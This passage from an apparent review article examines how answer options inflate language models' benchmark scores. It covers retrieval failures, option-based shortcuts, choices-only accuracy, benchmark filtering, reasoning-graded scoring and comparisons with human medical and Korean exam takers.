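- Two questions test whether the model has stored the fact. They supply the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. One passage, about the Scottish band Love and Money, breaks off just before the name of its bassist, Bobby Paterson.
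- Four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two reverse the question and ask which band he helped to form.
- Four multiple-choice questions cover the same ground as the recall questions, with three distractors each.

Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model passed either passage question, and as known only if it passed all four recall questions.

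The most capable models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall about a quarter to a third of them without a chain of thought. With one, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. The smaller Gemma 3 models lacked far more of the facts, from 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model to 85% for the 1-billion-parameter model. As models grow, more of their factual errors seem to come from failed recall.

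The different pass rules exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass at least one of two passage questions 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. Its storage and recall rates would differ by 33 points even though it answered both kinds of question equally well. The real distortion should be smaller because questions about the same fact are not independent. The two recall questions that ask for the same answer as the passage give a fairer figure. GPT-5 failed at least one of them for about 17% of the facts it had stored.

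Other comparisons are less sensitive to the pass rules. Gemini-3-Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most popular, a difference of 5 points. Among the stored facts, it recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points, so most of the obscure facts were evidently in the model but harder to recall.

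The multiple-choice results confirm, for real facts, the pattern Lin and colleagues found. Without answer options, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked directly and 74.0% when the question was reversed. With options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. The options should not have removed the disadvantage if the models had lacked the reverse link altogether.

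Thinking before answering had a similar effect. It recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. It also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think the extra text mainly helps the model retrieve what it has stored, because these questions needed no chain of deductions, though a model might occasionally work out a fact from other facts.

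The researchers compare this to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are sure they know a word but cannot produce it until they think of related things. They also mention the feeling of knowing, in which people predict that they would recognise an answer they cannot recall. This second comparison is looser, because the experiment tested whether models recognised answers, not whether they could predict that they would. The researchers do not claim that models have human-like memory.

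Training can also make stored facts easier to recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, attributes some wrong answers to the model assigning the correct answer a very low probability. It reports that rewarding a model's own rare correct answers improved its recall without teaching it new facts. The method works only if the model occasionally produces the right answer. If the model never gave an acceptable answer for the Volvo B58's manufacturer, for example, there would be nothing to reward.

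### Separating missing knowledge from failed retrieval

When a model gets an open-ended question wrong but picks the correct option in a multiple-choice version of the same question, the multiple-choice answer alone cannot show why. Further tests on that question can narrow down the explanation.

| What the model does on further tests | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Changes its choice when someone shuffles the options | Lucky guess |
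| Keeps choosing the correct option but cannot tell whether it is right when shown it alone | Elimination or another shortcut, with the answer itself unknown |
| Accepts the correct answer alone, rejects plausible wrong ones, and can complete a passage containing the fact | Failed retrieval |
| Accepts the correct answer only after substituting it into the problem | Ability to check a solution but not to find it |

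Only failed retrieval clearly supports the claim that the model already knew the answer. Guesses and shortcuts suggest that it didn't, as do the atmospheric problems on which a model calculated a wrong value and chose the nearest option. Checking a solution is an intermediate case, because it takes knowledge of the subject but not the knowledge needed to answer the open-ended question.

These tests could divide a format gap into parts. Suppose the model that scores 80% with four options and 60% without them has 6 questions in every 100 where it cannot produce the answer but can accept it and reject each distractor separately. Random guessing on the other 34 questions it missed without options would add 8.5 points on average, for a predicted multiple-choice score of 74.5%. The remaining 5.5 points would have to come from elimination or other shortcuts. The 6 points would count as failed retrieval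 only on factual questions, where the model cannot check the answer by calculation.

The researchers would have to repeat each judgment, since a model answering "true" or "false" at random would get all four options right one time in 16. They would also need new distractors, in case a model had learned to reject the familiar ones. Calderon and colleagues come closest to this design because they tested storage, recall and recognition on the same facts, but they showed all the options together. Chandak and colleagues tested the options separately but did not test whether the model had stored the relevant facts. Combining the two methods would be straightforward for factual questions in MMLU-Pro if someone found suitable source passages.

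Until someone does this, we won't know how much of the gap on the main benchmarks comes from failed retrieval. The share is probably larger for obscure facts and for models that answer immediately. Failure to retrieve a single fact is a less likely explanation on GPQA and the calculation questions in MMLU-Pro, because the model has to derive the answer. Reasoning models have a chance to recover stored facts before they answer, so more of their remaining gap is likely to reflect missing knowledge or reasoning ability. But even these models fail to retrieve some stored facts, as Calderon and colleagues' figure of 11% to 12% shows.

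## What models do with the answer options

An option-driven shortcut is a way of reaching the correct option that would not work with the stem alone. The table gives an example of each main shortcut.

| Shortcut | Example | Does the model need the stem? |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The options are food chains, and the model rejects one in which spiders eat grass and rabbits eat mice | Not always |
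| Nearest option | The model calculates 3.9, sees the options 2, 4, 8 and 16, and picks 4 | Yes |
| Substitution | The question asks which x makes x³ + x equal 130, and the model tries 3, 4, 5 and 6 until 5 works | Yes |
| Odd one out | The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the model picks the engine because the others belong in a kitchen | No |
| Inferring the question | The model guesses from the options that the question is about getting reliable results, and answers that question | No |

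The examples of elimination, odd one out and inferring the question are based on chains of thought from *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), in which the models could not see the question. The kitchen question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine without seeing the question.

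Some of these shortcuts take more knowledge than others. A model has to understand an equation to test a solution in it, but it can spot the odd option out without knowing any chemistry. Options can also clarify a vague stem. The options for the unfinished sentence about Goya show whether the examiner wants a place or an occupation. A model that uses them this way is making up for a poor question, so the marks it gains support the sceptics more than the inflation view.

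Researchers often test for shortcuts by hiding the stem and measuring choices-only accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right from the options alone. This test can't detect substitution or nearest-option matching, because both require the stem. A model could therefore score no better than chance without the stem and still benefit a lot from the options when it sees the full question.

### Before, after or never

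In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman and colleagues varied whether and when models saw the options. They tested 27 models, 11 of them reasoning models, on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and several collections of mathematics problems. In the first setup, a model saw the question and options together, reasoned in writing and chose a letter. In the second, it never saw the options and had to give its own answer. In the third, it reasoned from the question alone and saw the options only afterwards.

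Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options from the start than when they never saw them, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, got 77% right without options, so seeing them could have added at most 23 points. Random guessing explains some of these gaps, but after Raman and colleagues corrected for it, nearly every model still did better with the options.

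Three models with fewer than 14 billion parameters had the largest corrected gaps among reasoning models. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, which left little room for differences, and the bigger ones did better without options. The larger gaps therefore don't necessarily mean that small reasoning models are better at using options.

When a reasoning model was right with the options but wrong without them, it had chosen the option nearest to its wrong answer only about 23% of the time. The rest of these correct answers must have come from other shortcuts, a second attempt at the problem, or luck. The frequent nearest-option choices on the atmospheric problems may therefore be a poor guide to how reasoning models use options elsewhere. The share was much higher for some models without reasoning training, at 86% for Gemma-3-12B and 59% for Gemma-3-27B, but it was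 21% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Nearest-option matching also makes errors harder to diagnose. Test writers choose distractors to match common mistakes, so a model that picks 75 in the question about counting from 25 to 100 appears to have left out one of the endpoints. But it might have calculated 70 through a different mistake and picked 75 as the nearest option. The ICML 2026 version of *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* reports that a model's wrong choice is often misleading about its actual mistake.

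### Reasoning first, options second

Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is still a good proxy for open-ended performance if the model does all its reasoning before it sees the options. Here, a model without reasoning training works out an answer, sees the options and replies with a single letter. It can't redo the calculation or try each option in turn, so a correct letter usually means that it had already found the answer. It can still guess, so the score needs the usual correction for guessing.

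This remedy doesn't work for most reasoning models because they start reasoning again when the options appear. Qwen3 is an exception, since users can switch off its reasoning for the final step. The conclusion therefore applies mainly to models without reasoning training, although reasoning models tend to gain more from seeing the options.

Models also sometimes reach the right answer and then choose the wrong letter. In an appendix table, Raman and colleagues report that this happened at a rate of under 1% for Llama-3-8B and 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. The paper does not make clear what the Qwen figure is a share of, and it is hard to believe as a share of all the questions Qwen had answered correctly. To allow for these errors, they counted a question as correct if the model got it right either in the open-ended version or when it saw the options last.

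They then calculated how much of the benefit required the model to reason about the stem and the options together:

E_QMC = (A_QMC − A_MC) − (A_S − 1/k)

Here A_QMC is accuracy with the stem and options together, A_MC is accuracy with the options alone, and A_S is the combined score for the two attempts that began without options. Suppose a model scores 85% on ordinary four-option questions, 35% with the stem hidden, and 65% on the combined measure. Seeing the stem raises its accuracy by 50 points, and its combined score is 40 points above the 25% expected by chance. E_QMC is the difference, 10 points.

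The comparison covered the models without reasoning training and Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off at the last step. All but one had a positive E_QMC, even though the combined score gave them two chances, so cues in the options alone don't explain the whole benefit. When other reasoning models could reason again after seeing the options, their combined scores were higher than their ordinary multiple-choice scores, as expected given the extra attempt.

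The video experiments by Piercy and colleagues seem to conflict with this result. Hiding the options until the final answer never lowered their systems' accuracy by more than 3.4 points. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In a calculation, the options let a model check its result and start again, but only if it sees them while it can still write more than the answer letter. A system that has already found the relevant scene in a video can use the options almost as well at the end as at the beginning.

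### A strict grader

Part of the 30 to 40 point gap probably comes from the program that graded the open-ended answers. For numbers, it rounded the reference to as many decimal places as the model had given and required an exact match. If the reference was 0.33 and the model answered 0.3333, it got no credit. In multiple choice, the same model would have picked 0.33 and been marked correct. This would count as a question the model could answer only with the options, although it had made no mistake.

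The program could grade little besides numbers and formulas, so the gap mostly reflects questions on which a model can most easily plug in the options or look for the nearest value. Raman and colleagues left questions with answers such as "State law, because..." out of the open-ended comparison, so their gap may not apply to law or history. Chandak and colleagues found a drop of just over 20 points on GPQA Diamond questions that people had checked and graded by hand. The two results could differ because of the models, the questions or the stricter marking.

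Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with a statement that none of the other options was correct. This statement was true for one question in k. Most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower with this option than on ordinary multiple choice, which suggests they had relied partly on the correct answer being among the options.

### Answering with the question hidden

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another.

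| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Trained on options alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (image questions, with the images hidden too) | 10 | 51 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected subset of HellaSwag) | 25 | 93 |

Correct options evidently differ from distractors in ways that a model can learn. The classifier's 41% on MMLU-Pro may come largely from the six distractors that GPT-4-Turbo added to each question. If the classifier could recognise all six by their style, it would be choosing among the remaining four, and it scored a similar 39% on MMLU, which has four options. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but they also suspect that machine-written distractors make the problem worse.

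When Raman and colleagues hid the question and prompted models without training them on the options, nearly all the models did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect score. The trained classifier did better on MMLU-Pro, scoring 0.34 compared with 0.19 on MMLU on the same scale. Training explains at least some of the difference, since Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro was 23% before training and 41% afterwards. MMLU-Pro's options seem to contain more cues than MMLU's, but models that haven't trained on the options miss many of these cues.

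Models can beat chance without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave models a few examples and then only the answer options. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Larger models tended to score higher. The researchers found no evidence that the models had simply memorised the answers, and the appeal of each option on its own did not fully explain the results. The models seemed to compare the options with one another, and sometimes they could work out the missing question.

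In a follow-up, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5, which got 55.7% of the school science questions in ARC right from the options alone. One of the researchers sorted 180 of the models' chains of thought by strategy. Some relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the correct option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

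They argue that when a model answers correctly from the options alone, the benchmark is therefore not always flawed, since inferring the missing question and answering it takes skill. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it has little bearing on the format gap, because a model that can read the question doesn't need to guess it.

The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer. Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. The reasoning was therefore usually consistent with the choice, but a model could pick an option first and write a consistent explanation afterwards. Their kitchen question gives better evidence because they changed an option. When they replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle as the new odd one out and got the question wrong.

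### A judges' exam

One way to clean up a benchmark is to remove the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal court judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Civil Code will recognise the correct option as the wording of the law without seeing the question.

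Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the answer options, with the question hidden, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time. It tried each question eight times, with the options in random orders. It got 1,419 questions right on all eight attempts, whereas random guessing would produce fewer than one. Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times and a few with too many unreadable replies. On the remaining 8,128, still with the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

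The filter had removed the questions that Haiku could guess, but a stronger model could still guess many of the others. Similarly, GoldenSwag corrected HellaSwag so that models would do worse when prompted with only the options, but Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

A choices-only score above chance doesn't always mean a model has found a cue. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered exam by choosing A 92% of the time, and A happened to be correct for 29% of questions. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model would have scored from its position preferences alone and subtracted that from its actual score.

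| Model | Choices-only accuracy (%) | Expected from position habit (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.5 |

None of the other 13 models not used in the filtering scored more than 3.1 points above what its preference for certain answer positions would produce by itself. Earlier choices-only results that don't correct for this preference could be somewhat too high or too low, depending on the positions of the correct answers.

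The exam has been public since 2024, so models might have seen it in training. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave nearly the exact wording 8.6% of the time, which suggests some exposure, but it was no better at answering those questions from the options alone. Searching for the options in 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation would have given the correct answer to only 12.8% of the questions, so the models were probably not just recognising verbatim quotations.

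LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exam questions, does not have this weakness. It lists its statements in the stem and has options such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% on these questions with the stem visible and 22.8% with it hidden, slightly below chance. Such options contain nothing to recognise, but a model that can read the stem could still use them to rule out combinations.

### Does reasoning make the cues more useful?

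The studies appear to disagree about whether reasoning helps models answer when they see only the options. In Raman and colleagues' choices-only test, the lowest-scoring reasoning model outscored the best model without reasoning training. But Balepur and colleagues found that turning on reasoning improved choices-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the question was visible. Giving GPT-5 Mini more time to reason raised its choices-only accuracy only slightly.

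Ovcharov concludes that reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for success when the question is hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat chance when it replied with only a letter. When he told it to reason step by step on a sample of 400 questions, its choices-only accuracy rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the question visible, the same instruction clearly improved accuracy, from 73.8% to 80.5%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote well over a thousand tokens per question but scored no better than chance from the options alone.

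Differences in study design probably explain most of the disagreement. Raman and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models, and every model wrote out a chain of thought in the choices-only test. The reasoning models' advantage must therefore have come from something else, such as their training or their more recent base models. Ovcharov, like Balepur and colleagues, turned reasoning on and off within the same model, which is a better test of what reasoning adds.

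The questions also differ, because a model can rule out an impossible food chain with a little thought but can't work out the wording of a Ukrainian statute by reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 got only 67% of the filtered exam questions right even when it could see the answer options, compared with 96% for GPT-5.6, so it may have known too little of the law to recognise the correct ones.

### When the model can read the question

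A model that can find the answer from the options alone doesn't necessarily do so when it also sees the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested this with 820 two-option questions. The same two options could appear with a different question and a different correct answer, so a model that ignored the question would choose the same option both times and get one wrong. None of the 12 models tested seemed to rely on the options alone.

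This is consistent with Raman and colleagues' results. Qwen3-32B, their best model with the question hidden, scored 13 points above chance, whereas large models gained 30 to 40 points from the options in the ordinary test. Much of that gain must have come from using the question and the options together, which Balepur and Rudinger's test was not designed to detect.

However, most of the 820 questions test common sense or school science, which models can usually answer from the question alone. Models have more reason to use cues when they don't know the answer. A model that gets 60% of MMLU-Pro right without options, roughly the score of the largest Qwen3 model Chandak and colleagues tested, would gain 4 points by guessing randomly on the other 40%. It would gain about 16 points if it could use cues as well as the trained classifier and the cues worked equally well on the questions it had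 missed. The extra 12 points would be enough to explain much of a typical guess-adjusted gap, but the real contribution is probably smaller because untrained models find fewer cues.

Some results on difficult questions do suggest that cues matter. On SuperGPQA, Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored only slightly higher with the question than without it when they answered immediately, but the difference was noticeably larger with reasoning turned on. A model that answers a hard question without reasoning may get much of its score from the options, though the researchers would have to compare its answers question by question to be sure.

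### Who knows what about the cake?

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at how options affect a model that has read the question. Its stories are followed by questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" To answer, the model has to keep track of who saw the cake move and who knew that others had seen it. The multiple-choice version has six possible answers plus "I don't know", which is never correct. The distractors come from the story and sometimes include the answer to a simpler question, such as where Ben himself thinks the cake is.

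The table compares the two formats. Its last column shows the score expected if a model guessed at random among the six possible answers on every question it missed without options.

| Model | Open-ended (%) | With options (%) | Expected with random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0 | 92.4 | 45.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4 | 58.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2 | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2 | 30.0 | 46.8 |
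| Gemma 4 31B | 33 | 45 | 44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25 | 37 | 38 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gained 58 points when given the answer options, far more than guessing could provide, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with them. No single correction for the format would work for both models. Gemma and Qwen3 gained almost exactly what random guessing would produce.

However, Gemma and Qwen3 were evidently still using the story. You and colleagues blocked each model's access to one paragraph at a time and measured how much the probability of its answer fell. In 74% to 75% of correct multiple-choice answers, the most influential paragraph was the one that settled the question. This was also true of answers that the models got right only with the options. The match with random guessing may be a coincidence, with elimination raising the score and tempting distractors lowering it.

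The models relied less on the story when they had answer options. Blocking the deciding paragraph cut the probability of Gemma's answer by a factor of about 20 million in the open-ended format, but only about 8,000 with the options. On the questions with the most layers of belief, blocking that paragraph cut the probability of Qwen3's answer by a factor of less than three. You et al. think the models were answering these questions partly by elimination.

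This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can use the options and the relevant information in the question at the same time. But it comes from two open-weight models on one unusual kind of question, and it can't explain Claude's much larger gain, because the researchers could not examine Claude's internals in the same way.

### The right letter for the wrong reason

Another way to detect shortcuts is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhang and Nguyen, in *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, did this with 21 models on the full GPQA set and on 500 exam-style questions about Amazon's cloud services. A model got credit only if it chose the correct option and a language-model judge, using the official explanation as a reference, found its explanation sound.

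| Model | GPQA, letter only (%) | GPQA, letter and reasoning (%) | Cloud, letter only (%) | Cloud, letter and reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 83.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (first version) | 52.9 | 38.8 | 87.4 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9 | 22.5 | 70.4 | 25.0 |

Lucky guesses would account for much of the drop on GPQA. By the know-or-guess formula, Claude Sonnet 4's score of 62.3% implies that it knew about 50% of the answers, almost the same as its score after the reasoning check. Llama 3.3's 48.9% implies that it knew about 32%, so lucky guesses alone wouldn't explain its fall to 22.5%. Zhang and Nguyen saw some models calculate a wrong value and choose the nearest option, but they didn't count how often this happened.

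The grading was also strict. The GPQA instructions limited reasoning to four or five sentences, and on conceptual questions models could lose the mark for failing to explain why important wrong options were wrong. A model could therefore reach the right answer and still lose the mark for a poor explanation. When the researchers showed Llama 3.3 five worked examples with explanations, its drop on GPQA shrank from 26 points to 20. The judge for GPQA was Claude Sonnet 4, and the four models with the smallest drops were all versions of Claude Sonnet. They may have reasoned better, but a judge model may also score explanations higher when they resemble its own.

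Grading the reasoning can also catch errors that removing the options would miss. One GPQA question asks how many oxygen atoms are in the main product when methyl 2-oxocyclohexane-1-carboxylate is heated with sodium hydroxide and then with acid. The product is cyclohexanone, which has one. A model wrongly identified it as methyl cyclopentanone, which also has one oxygen atom, and chose the correct option. Its answer would also have been marked correct in an open-ended test, because the question asks only for the number.

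## How much human test-takers lose without options

People also score higher when they can see answer options, so a drop in a model's score without them doesn't by itself change how the model compares with people. Whichever scored higher with options falls behind only if it loses more than the other and the difference is larger than its original lead. A fair comparison therefore needs both drops, ideally measured on the same questions.

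Comparing a model's gap with the human gap also helps show how much of it comes from poor conversion. People also lose marks when a stem is vague or a grader is too strict. If a model loses more than people do on the same questions with the same grading, the questions are less likely to explain the excess. This check isn't perfect, because students may know from their course what kind of answer an examiner wants.

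Much of the human evidence comes from medical schools, where multiple choice has long been controversial. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) write in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* that some US state medical boards stopped recognising the national board's exams after it introduced multiple-choice questions in the 1950s.

### Seeing the same question twice

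Newble and colleagues (1979), in *A comparison of multiple-choice tests and free-response tests in examinations*, tested medical students and doctors on clinical questions suited to a hospital intern. Participants scored significantly higher with options in every test. The researchers put this down mainly to cueing, in which an option prompts an answer the candidate would not otherwise have given. They concluded that final medical exams should consist mostly of open-ended questions.

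*Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions for undergraduate assessment* (Sam, Hameed and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot in which 266 medical students answered 15 questions without options and then the same 15 with them. The students did better the second time, but some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to think about each question, since people tend to improve their answers when they review them.

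Giving the multiple-choice version first creates a different problem, because students may remember the options. Mee and colleagues describe a 2018 follow-up with 60 questions in which half of the students took the multiple-choice version first. The difference between the formats was much smaller for that half. Researchers testing a model can avoid both problems by asking each version in a separate conversation.

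The same group's 2019 follow-up tested whether random guessing could explain the students' gains. A student who couldn't answer an open-ended question would have a 20% chance of guessing correctly among five options. The students did substantially better than that. However, they again saw the options only after trying the open-ended version, so rereading may have helped.

### A randomised test in a real exam

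Mee and colleagues avoided these order effects by never showing a student the same question twice. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and made an open-ended version of each by deleting the options and rewording the final line. "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" became "What is the most likely diagnosis?"

They then added the questions to an internal medicine exam that students took between August 2018 and July 2019, usually for course credit. Each student received four of the questions, two in each format, chosen at random. On average, 176 students answered each open-ended question.

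Three physicians read samples of the replies and rejected 29 of the 100 questions as too ambiguous without options. For example, a question about the best next step in diagnosis may be clear when it lists five laboratory tests, but without the list a student could reasonably suggest a scan or a physical examination. Professionals had written, edited and pretested all the questions, so the rejections support the sceptics' view that even good multiple-choice questions often convert badly to open-ended ones.

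Four nurse practitioners and physician assistants graded the replies to the other 71 questions, and the physicians settled any disagreements. Pairs of graders agreed on 98% of replies on average. Students answered 80% of the questions correctly with options and 65% without them, a format gap of 15 points.

If the questions had five options, random guessing on the 35% that students missed without options would add 7 points to their scores, leaving a gap of 8 points after adjusting for guessing. But Mee and colleagues argue that students rarely guess at random. Random guessers would choose every option equally often, yet on average only 1% of students chose the least popular wrong answer. Random guessing therefore probably added only about one point.

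This estimate leaves out students who ruled out some options and then guessed among the rest. These students used partial knowledge, as did those who recognised the answer when they saw it. The two groups probably account for most of the human gap, so the guess-adjustment formula may overstate the role of luck.

### Does the format change who does well?

Mee and colleagues also measured how well each question separated strong students from weak ones by correlating success on the question with the student's score on the rest of the exam. The average correlation was 0.18 with options and 0.19 without them, even though the rest of the exam was all multiple choice. They conclude that the two formats measure very similar abilities on somewhat different scales.

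This supports the defenders of multiple choice on ranking, but not on score levels. If the pass mark were 70%, an average student would pass in one format and fail in the other. The correlations are also low, as is usual for single questions, so they can't rule out moderate differences in what the formats measure.

*Identifying academic success and underperformance* cites several studies in which open-ended questions distinguished stronger from weaker students better than multiple-choice questions did. Mee and colleagues think this may be because open-ended questions are harder. A question distinguishes best among students when roughly half of them can answer it. Their simulation suggests that the added difficulty could account for the advantage.

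Thirteen of the 71 questions were easier without options, an effect that researchers call negative cueing. The usual explanation is that one wrong option is especially tempting. Mee and colleagues tested this by comparing how often test-takers chose the most popular wrong option on these questions and on the others, and found no significant difference. Some of the 13 may have been easier only by chance.

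Four questions became very hard without options. One asked for the most appropriate next step in diagnosis, and the correct answer was that no further testing was needed. Students who couldn't see that option may have assumed they had to name a test. Nothing in the replies to the other three suggested that the questions were ambiguous, and many of the wrong replies resembled the original distractors. Students evidently made the mistakes the question writers had expected, but more of them avoided those mistakes when they could also see the correct answer.

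Students averaged 105 seconds on an open-ended question and 83 seconds on a multiple-choice one. The extra 22 seconds is more than a medical student would need to type a short phrase, so Mee and colleagues suspect that producing an answer also takes more thought than choosing one. Chandak and colleagues found that models, by contrast, wrote more when they had options.

### Do experts lose less?

Newble and colleagues found that the more competent doctors gained less from the options than junior students did. This suggests that expert overseers would lose less accuracy without options than the students in most of these studies did.

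Part of that pattern follows from the scores alone, because people who know more of the answers gain less from guessing. Newble and colleagues' questions were at intern level, so experienced doctors probably had few answers left to guess. GPQA's questions are meant to be hard even for specialists, who would then have more to gain from options.

A better test of expertise would take the questions people miss without options and measure what share they get right with them. In Mee and colleagues' exam, students missed 35% of the questions without options and scored 15 percentage points higher with them, a net recovery of 43% of the misses. If specialists missed 40% of a harder test without options and recovered the same share, their format gap would be 17 points, larger than the students'.

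The same calculation gives about 50% for GPT-4 on MMLU, using accuracies that Myrzakhan and colleagues measured. For the average of the 11 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* on GPQA Diamond, it gives about 31%. The students fall between the two. These figures come from different questions with different numbers of options, so they show only that the human gap is not obviously smaller than the models' gap.

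### People and models on the same medical questions

*It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models on FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions that exist in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Without options, people's scores fell by 22.3 points, while the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B fell by an average of 39.4 points.

The researchers call the models' loss an "absolute deterioration", which should mean percentage points rather than a percentage of the starting score. They compare the human figure with it directly, so that figure is probably in points too. If it were a percentage of the starting score, the human loss in points would be even smaller, because starting scores can't exceed 100%.

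On these figures, a model that loses the average amount would need to lead people by more than 17.1 points on the multiple-choice version to stay ahead on the open-ended one. If the model scored 85% and people scored 75% on the multiple-choice version, their open-ended scores would be 45.6% and 52.7%.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the 17.1-point difference. With four options, a test-taker who misses another 10% of the open-ended questions can expect to gain only 2.5 more points from guessing. For guessing to account for the full difference, the models would have had to score about 69 points below people on the open-ended questions.

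The comparison with people is therefore good evidence that the multiple-choice format inflates models' scores, at least for these three models. Poor question stems may have lowered both people's and models' scores on the open-ended version, but they would explain the models' larger loss only if they hurt the models more. This could happen if people were better at inferring what the examiner wanted.

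Singh and colleagues also hid more and more of each stem. With the whole stem hidden, the models still scored an average of 6.7 points above chance on multiple choice, and GPT-4o got 37.3% right. Their open-ended scores were close to zero. Some cues in the options clearly helped, but this advantage is much smaller than the models' 39-point loss.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may lose less. *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (2024) compared several models on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and on an open-ended version of it. Every model lost accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1's loss was modest, and Aloe-Beta, a family of medically fine-tuned models, also lost relatively little.

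In *From Small to Large*, however, the accuracy of the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna still fell sharply without options, and medical training seemed to make models rely more on them. Neither comparison included people, so it is unclear whether current models lose more than people do on medical questions.

### Korea's university entrance exam

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) is a collection of mathematics questions from Korea's national university entrance exam between 2014 and 2025. For 339 of them, it includes the share of students who answered wrongly, based on very large national cohorts. Of these 339 questions, 203 had five options and 136 required students to write an answer.

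The researchers gave models all 339 questions without options. No student answered the same question in both formats, so the results don't show how much accuracy students lose without options. But on the 136 questions that were open-ended from the start, neither the students nor the models saw options. The table groups these questions by how many students got them wrong and gives the models' average accuracy in each group.

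| Students who answered wrongly | Number of questions | Models with little or no reasoning (%) | Models with extra reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 37 | 49.9 | 85.1 |
| 51–75% | 30 | 39.6 | 78.1 |
| 76% or more | 69 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

On the hardest questions, no more than 24% of students gave the right answer, compared with an average of 59% for models with extra reasoning. Neither the students nor the models had answer options, so options can't explain this lead.

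The best models also did well on the full set, even though they had to answer without the options that students had been given for most of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 99.4% right, GPT-5.1 got 93.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87.6%. All three beat the students' average, which can't have been above about 66% given how many of the questions fell into the two harder groups.

Park and colleagues' figures also indirectly suggest that options helped the students. Among questions that 51% to 75% of students got wrong, models with extra reasoning scored 78% on those that had always been open-ended. The published averages imply that they scored about 67% on those converted from multiple choice.

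Guessing could explain this. If 40% of students choose correctly among five options, only 25% knew the answer under the know-or-guess model. A multiple-choice question can therefore be harder than an open-ended one with the same human error rate. But the two groups of questions may also differ in other ways, such as topic.

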